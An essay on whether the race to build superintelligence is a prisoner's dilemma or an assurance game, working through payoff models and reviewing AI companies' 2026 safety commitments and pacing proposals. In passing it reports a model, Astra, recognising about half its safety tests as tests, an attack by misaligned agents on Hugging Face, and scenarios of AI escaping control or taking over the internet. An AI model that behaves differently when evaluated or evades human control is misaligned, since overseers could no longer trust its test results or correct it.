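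*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reports that students who understand the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) often ask why anyone is still building it. The usual answer is that if we don't, our rivals will. That answer fits both a race in which racing is the best reply and one in which trust is the obstacle, so it doesn't show which one we are in.

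### Two games with the same bad outcome

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised it in 1950, and says Albert Tucker later named it. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. In an assurance game, by contrast, each player wants to cooperate only if the other does.

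Suppose two developers each lose 3 by holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma below, each developer's restraint gives both of them 2. In the assurance game, each gains 4 from restraint, but only if both hold back, because a single careless project is enough to cause the disaster.

| Game | This developer | Payoff if the other holds back | Payoff if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Holds back | 1 | −1 |
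| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Holds back | 1 | −3 |
| Assurance game | Races | 0 | 0 |

Once both developers are racing, an observer could not tell the games apart. In each game, both developers get a payoff of 0 and would prefer the 1 they could have had, but neither gains by stopping alone.

The remedies differ, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 1 more whatever the other developer does, so the payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty greater than 1. In the assurance game, a developer will hold back without any penalty if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth p − 3(1 − p) more than racing, which is above 0 when p is more than 75 percent. An inspector who reports that the rival has stopped can therefore end the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report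 achieves nothing unless somebody punishes cheating.

### How nine small risks add up

Which game fits AI depends partly on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose each of nine developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster. The probability that none of them causes one is 0.98⁹, or 83.4 percent.

| What the developers do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| All nine run a 2% risk | 16.6% |
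| One halves its risk | 15.8% |
| One stops completely | 14.9% |
| All nine halve their risk | 8.6% |

If a developer loses 6 by halving the risk, a selfish developer will do it alone only if it would lose more than about 705 in the disaster. But if it would lose more than about 75, it will gain from a rule that makes all nine developers do it. Over most of the range between those figures, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

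Near the top of the range, the developers are in an assurance game. Once the other eight have halved their risks, the ninth developer's care removes slightly more danger, because another developer is less likely to cause the disaster anyway. A developer that would lose between 650 and 705 will therefore take the precaution if all the others do, but not if none do.

That range is narrow because each risk is small. Suppose instead that two developers each have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster if they race and no chance if they stop. The total risk falls from 75 to 50 percent when one stops, and from 50 percent to zero when the second does, so stopping reduces the risk by twice as much if the other developer has already stopped. Large individual risks therefore make an assurance game more likely, while small ones tend to leave a prisoner's dilemma.

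The developers' risks may not be independent. If they use similar methods, they may all overlook the same flaw. The total risk would then be below 16.6 percent, but one developer's extra care might reduce it even less.

### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. It avoids one with probability s, and otherwise everyone is ruined.

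A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary randomly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The second team then gets about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It does better by overtaking when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader has to reduce its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be perfectly safe and still stay in front.

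The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these overall risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

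Less enmity always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, never take more risk than teams that know more, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. More knowledge doesn't always increase the risk, however. In the third row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability take fewer risks than teams that know only their own.

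A more recent model seems to point the other way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. If the hazard is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last.

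Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it releases a product can race and build a lead before its rival responds, and racing becomes more tempting the longer that response is delayed.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and never respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. The firms in the 2026 model can see whether a rival has sped up and can race in response. Knowing what a rival is doing can therefore support restraint, even though knowing how strong it is can encourage risk-taking. Inspectors would ideally report whether a developer is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how far ahead or behind it is.

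### How much trust is enough

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general test for whether a company will cooperate on safety. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. The company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only its rival does, and d if neither does. Five things therefore help: more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from joint cooperation (a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (b), a smaller gain from cheating (c), and a worse result when everyone cheats (d).

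In a prisoner's dilemma, c is greater than a and d is greater than b, so cheating is the better reply whatever the rival does, and trust alone is not enough. Askell and colleagues note that any change in payoffs or trust that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, which they call a stag hunt, but not the other way round. Liability law changes several of the terms at once by making cheating less profitable whether or not the rival cheats. Repeated dealings can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, because a company that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow.

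Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing to build superintelligence would be in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions used to justify racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

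If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, these dangers are smaller, but there is also less reason to race. The argument's strength is that it does not require anyone to settle how powerful the technology will be.

In an example by Katzke and Futerman, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the test above, a state should hold back if 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), where p is the chance that its rival holds back. This is true whenever p is above about 11 percent. The required trust is so low because the example makes joint restraint worth five times the next-highest payoff.

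Another of their examples requires far more trust. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would then build superintelligence, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too.

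The argument also depends on states caring more about survival than about winning. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake might race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Works that describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma tend to assume something like this preference. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so slowing down always looks like a loss. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions for coordination failure and argues that AI development meets all of them. One is that racing is the better choice whatever others do, which is the point the two sides dispute.

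Abraham and colleagues turn the dispute into a comparison of two quantities. The first country to develop AI that can replace people at most tasks gets A, and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared cost, c. A cautious country facing one that accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is the larger. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating a reckless one. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth an extra 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 30, each would rather be cautious as long as the other is.

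In this model, one country accelerating is enough to cause the full harm. Once one country accelerates, the other can't prevent any of that harm by being cautious, so a race can continue no matter how bad the expected disaster is.

### When the cost of losing control exceeds the prize

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption and let danger depend on who wins. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

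- the capability gap, Δ, which is zero when the states are equally able
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control, C, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result less predictable

A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. One that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. With s for a state's own safety and s′ for its rival's, its expected payoff is

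P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

Racing while a rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by eᴮ, where B = (1 − s)/σ. If the states are equally able and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise from even to about 4.5 to 1. The racing state then wins 82 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

Two thresholds follow. Suppose the rival pauses. Let P be a state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and R its chance if it races. Racing brings an extra R − P chance of the winner's advantage, but whenever the state wins, it risks turning a gain of 1 into a loss of C. It should pause if

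R(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ (R − P)W

With W at 1, this becomes 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.32, so C must be at least 1.59.

If the rival races, a state that pauses wins only 18 percent of the time. Call that chance Q. Pausing is still the better reply if

Q[1 − s(1 − W) + (1 − s)C] ≥ PsW

With the same numbers, C must now be at least 8.86. This threshold is much higher because pausing alone reduces risk only slightly in this model. The rival becomes more likely to win, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

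In the appendix, Roussel and colleagues solve both conditions for C:

- if the rival pauses: C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- if the rival races: C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

The same formulas apply to both states, where P is each state's own chance of winning. The table shows what happens to two equally able states as C rises and everything else stays the same.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Only this state races | Only the rival races | Both race |
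|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, losing control is as bad as a safe win is good. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 instead of 0.50. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption, and between equal states it is a prisoner's dilemma.

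When C is 4, a state whose rival pauses gets 0.50 by pausing and only 0.20 by racing. It no longer wants to exploit the other's restraint, but it still prefers to race if the other does. They call this outcome Trust, an assurance game. By the test of Askell and colleagues, each state will pause only if it thinks the other is at least 31 percent likely to pause.

When C is 10, pausing is slightly better even against a rival that races, so both pause without needing assurance. This outcome is called Safe Harmony.

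The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires a capability gap. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice (a gap of 0.2). For any C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway. When the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so the laggard races.

Assurance would not help here, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause, but a payment could work. With C at 2, the laggard gains about 0.09 by racing, while the leader would gain about 0.37 if the laggard stopped, so the leader could share enough of the benefits to make both better off.

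A smaller prize also makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, since cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a government can found an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory is good. None of this evidence shows whether a government's estimate of C is above or below 1.59.

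### How far the thresholds depend on the assumptions

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Those surveys concerned advanced AI in general, not the extra danger of racing compared with pausing, so the figure is little more than an illustration.

Raising the risk unexpectedly widens the range of C in which equal states are in an assurance game. With a 5 percent risk, the range runs from about 2.9 to 5.2. With a 30 percent risk, it runs from about 0.6 to 21. This happens because the model assumes that danger rises with speed. A state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the value of B, so its rival has more to fear from pausing alone. If reckless methods turned out to be dangerous without being much faster, both thresholds would be lower.

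A more important assumption is that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. In the nine-developer calculation, every project adds to the danger. Suppose instead that each racing state has an independent 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever wins. If both race, the total risk is 27.75 percent, and a state that pauses alone cuts it to 15 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the game is an assurance game only when C is between about 1.3 and 1.6. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. Whether trust is the main obstacle therefore depends heavily on whether the losing project remains dangerous. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might continue its project, but leave that case for later work.

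Pausing is also more attractive in the model than a lasting ban would be, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. Pausing in this sense is closer to slow, careful development than to giving up the technology. A state that badly wanted superintelligence would need to fear disaster more to accept a ban with no end date than to accept this kind of pause.

Governments and firms also have options between racing and pausing. A government could require more testing while development continued, and Roussel and colleagues expect such a middle course to be rational sometimes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can choose any speed, and a steady pace just within the limits of safety research can last. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that risks that accumulate during the race could create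 conditions for cooperation.

But restraint can also become harder as a race unfolds and one side falls behind, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports. A state that would pause while level with its rival might abandon the pause after a setback, and a model with a single choice at the start cannot represent that change.

Two-player models understate how hard the problem is among companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the market is larger than a critical size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The paper also shows that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so the risk rises even if no firm becomes richer or inherently more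 reckless.

A state is also made up of many decision-makers with different incentives. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government has to consider the next presidential election, which may reward short-term success over long-term safety. A country could be in an assurance game with its rival while its own companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. Its government could then sincerely promise restraint but fail to deliver it, unless it had already bound the companies by law. A rival would be right to doubt such a promise even if it trusted the people who made it.

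### When the players disagree about the danger

All the thresholds so far are based on the assumption that both sides hold the same view of the danger. Suppose two equally able states disagree, and one puts C at 4 while the other puts it at 1. The worried state would pause if it expected the other to do so. But the less worried state would race either way, and the worried state, knowing this, races too. Better inspection would only confirm the worried state's expectation that its rival would race.

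An agreement could still succeed, because both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The less worried state would gain only 0.07 by cheating on a rival that paused, so a small penalty would be enough to keep it in the agreement. That state is in a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in an assurance game, so the agreement has to deter the less worried state from cheating and assure the other that its rival will pause.

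When people disagree enough about the risk of disaster, some may not want an agreement at all. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who are always safe get 59 each over the whole race. Two who are always unsafe get 68 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster, which is a better expected result if the risk is below about 13 percent. A player who puts the risk at 30 percent expects 47.6 if both are unsafe and would welcome a rule against unsafe play, while one who puts it at 10 percent expects 61.2 and would vote against the rule, even if it were perfectly enforced.

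The second player, like a developer that doubts restraint does much good, is not free-riding when it votes no. Penalties could force it to comply and payments could compensate it, but assurance would have no effect. Evidence about the risk might change its vote, but only if it raised the player's estimate from 10 percent to above 13 percent.

Askell and colleagues describe how differences in perceived danger spread mistrust. A company that sees little danger thinks it has little to lose by cutting corners. More cautious companies expect this, so they become less confident that others will show restraint if they do. They also fear the consequences more if the careless company gets ahead.

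States can fall into the same trap when they agree about the danger but don't know that they agree. Suppose both put C at 4, so each would pause if it saw at least a 31 percent chance of the other pausing. If each thinks it more than 69 percent likely that the other puts C at only 1 and will race, both race, even though neither wants to exploit the other and both would rather stop. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation requires both a shared assessment of the risk and a way to check compliance. A government that privately fears losing control but publicly talks only about winning makes that shared assessment harder to reach, because its rival must judge its intentions partly by what it says.

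## What AI companies do when they want everyone bound

Company leaders can reduce this kind of mistrust by publicly stating the conditions under which they would hold back, and several did so in 2026. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. According to the transcript in Shapira's *Special Report*, he replied, "I think so," but added that coordination would be hard.

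Hassabis expressed conditional support but didn't commit his company to anything. Later in the year, a policy lead at Google DeepMind replied with a mocking meme to a post favouring a coordinated slowdown, and Shapira complained that nobody could tell whether Hassabis spoke for the company. Anthropic has written down its own terms, which it changed in February.

### Anthropic gives up a promise to stop alone

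Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules on the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases more dangerous models. According to the policy's changelog, the October 2024 version kept the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That wording did not mention rivals, so if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, it had to stop even if its competitors continued.

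The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem.

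In the nine-developer example, a developer that holds back alone loses 5, but the other eight gain 1 each. But Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace, the careful one could no longer do its safety research, and the world might end up less safe. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. If Anthropic is right, b is negative when only one developer holds back, and even a completely unselfish company would carry on. The argument may be true, but it is a convenient belief for a company that sells AI, and it depends on how much the company's presence improves its rivals' conduct.

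Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests for dangerous abilities had given ambiguous results, so it often could not show others that a model was dangerous. American politics had turned against regulation. One company alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. The research organisation RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

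By contrast, Anthropic introduced safeguards in May 2025, mainly to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The burden on the company was reasonable, and it promises to keep the safeguards whatever its rivals do. This is roughly what the theory predicts for precautions that place little burden on a company.

Anthropic could have kept its old promise in name by defining the future safeguards loosely, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Its openness helps rivals know what to expect, but it also shows them that the company will rewrite a promise it expects to become too burdensome. Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third.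 In May 2025 it released a third-level model, Claude Opus 4, without having fully defined the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the changelog shows that it had abandoned the commitment that March.

### When the new policy still requires delay

An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic must delay development or release. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

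1. Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay until it can.

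A third clause applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but it does not have to delay.

The most dangerous kind of race is one in which a close rival has weak safeguards, and no clause requires Anthropic to delay in that case. A single careless rival releases Anthropic from the second duty, however careful the others are, so the duty works like a minimum-participation clause that requires everyone to take part. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 64 percent with two rivals but only 17 percent with eight.

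Anthropic can also carry on when the evidence is uncertain, because it has to delay only when the evidence is clear or strong. It admits that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgment. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust that helps govern the company must also approve it. Outside experts must review some of the reports on highly capable models, but they can only comment.

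OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the company's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under clauses like these, if a third company carelessly releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may lower its standards, and Anthropic then no longer has to match OpenAI's old ones. Cooperation among the students in the Zurich experiment could collapse in much the same way.

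### A letter from employees, then a plan

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that the number had passed 1,300 by the autumn. A letter cannot slow any company down, but the leaders of each company could see from this one that many people across the industry shared the concern. Employees also have some influence through their choice of employer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

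In September, Amodei used the letter's title for his own plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted to give companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check, without halting training.

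His plan has three steps, which he separated by how many others each would need.

- Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its work. It committed itself to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
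- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy but slows a company very little, so it is the step a company can most easily take alone. It also makes the other steps more practical. As The New Indian Express points out, a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Companies could therefore trust an agreed speed limit only if someone inside each company could see which models its researchers were using, and for what.

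The heads of three rivals responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right," according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support.

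These replies committed the companies to much less than the plan would require. Altman promised only the first step. *AI #197*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, later described OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from customers would not address Amodei's first concern, because companies use models internally to help build their successors.

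The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that laws take time, so companies should voluntarily set shared standards in the meantime. But neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed his three-step plan, and by December only the first step had gone ahead.

### What Anthropic did by itself in November

On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of frontier AI. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He believes that safe AI is possible, and added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. That would be a promise to stop alone, but it would apply only if the company's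 own beliefs changed.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the abilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said the company might lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

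Suppose a company trains four such models a year. Its capability researchers would have to do without the newest model for 56 days of the year with a 14-day wait, 240 days with a 60-day wait, and 360 days with a 90-day wait. With the 90-day wait, they would almost always be working with the previous generation. A company that accepted either of the longer waits alone would probably lose far more ground to its rivals than one that waited 14 days.

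Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the shorter wait almost worthless. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, so six waits of 14 days would postpone the disaster by 84 days. His calculation leaves out any useful work safety researchers might do in the extra time, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting the wait. But he also assumes no other progress during the waits, which makes them look more effective than they would be.

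Anthropic's other measures were probably harder on it. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own use of another while testing continued. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

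Amodei pointed out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, losing six weeks would halve its lead. The February policy does not seem to have required Anthropic to give up that time. With rivals a few months behind, it could hardly have had clear evidence that none would soon catch up. It also does not seem to have had strong evidence that every close rival was safe. Rodriguez reports that outside testers could not tell whether OpenAI's model Astra was safe, partly because Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests.

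The policy may soon become more relevant. In November METR, a nonprofit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is close to the doubling that defines a "highly capable" model. But the policy measures progress against 2018 to 2024, so METR's figure isn't enough to establish whether any model meets that definition.

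OpenAI has also held back to its own disadvantage. When it found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. It then released the model despite the testers' doubts. Rodriguez credits OpenAI for the pause but uses the release to argue that companies under competitive pressure cannot be relied on to stop when it matters most.

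### Limits that every company would accept

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

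A limit like this restricts the leading developers first, so by the test applied earlier to companies' support for regulation, the proposal is better evidence of sincerity than another call for transparency. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, so they have not yet agreed to give anything up.

The companies would also have to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

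perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had changed over time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on perplexity would also give companies a reason to put more effort into other ways of improving AI, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. That kind of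 training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

Kaplan's objections seem sound, but a company could raise them just as easily to delay an agreement as to improve it. Publishing the figures is some evidence that he wants a better agreement, since it gave OpenAI information that an agreement would need. Proposing a better measure would be stronger evidence of that.

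The table brings together the year's main restrictions and proposals, as they stood in early December.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | Unilateral or conditional | Who verifies it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of highly capable models (February) | Anthropic | Conditional on a clear lead or on careful rivals | Anthropic's leaders, with outside review of some reports | In force, with regular risk reports |
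| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July) | Nobody | An appeal by employees | Nobody | More than 1,300 signatures |
| Embedded evaluators (September) | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Unilateral | The evaluators themselves | Evaluators have begun work at Anthropic; OpenAI allows some form of access |
| Shared limits on the rate of progress (September) | Companies in democratic countries, then others | Conditional | Embedded evaluators | No agreement |
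| Pause in the largest training run | OpenAI | Unilateral | OpenAI | Lasted a few weeks; OpenAI later released Astra |
| Later start for the next model (November) | Anthropic | Unilateral | Anthropic | Start moved from November to January |
| 14-day wait (November) | Anthropic | Unilateral, as an experiment | Embedded evaluators could check it | Announced for new frontier models |
| 60- to 90-day wait (November) | All frontier developers | Needs a law | A government agency | No law |
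| Limits on capability (November) | Companies that agree to them | Conditional | Undecided | OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity figures |

AI companies have carried out only the measures they could take alone. Every measure that depends on others is still a proposal, except the February policy, and Anthropic decides for itself how to interpret that policy.

### The case against stopping alone

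While the companies were setting out these terms, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company should wait for others before stopping. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began the dispute with a post called *Against SURA*. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if the race continues without them, and that safety-minded employees must quit.

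Scott Alexander thinks a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. In Astral Codex Ten's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China that both sides could check, while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. As Mowshowitz summarises the rest of Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, people should work for Plan A but also prepare for its failure, and a safety-minded company that stops alone makes the fallback, Plan C, less likely to succeed.

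Under Plan C, safety-minded companies would build as large a lead as they could. Just before AI became dangerously powerful, they would pause together, use their lead to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before careless rivals caught up. Alexander puts the overall risk of disaster at about 25 percent and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90 percent chance of working.

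Whether Alexander is right depends mainly on how much stopping would raise the chance of a worldwide pause and how much worse the race would be without the safety-minded companies. Suppose a worldwide pause would give humanity a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster, and has a 10 percent chance of happening if those companies keep going. The last column of the table shows how high that 10 percent would have to rise to make stopping worthwhile.

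| View of the race | Chance of avoiding disaster if safety-minded companies race too | Chance if they stop and the others race | Chance of a worldwide pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their lead helps a lot | 75% | 60% | 49% |
| Their lead helps a little | 75% | 70% | 28% |
| The race is nearly hopeless either way | 20% | 15% | 16% |

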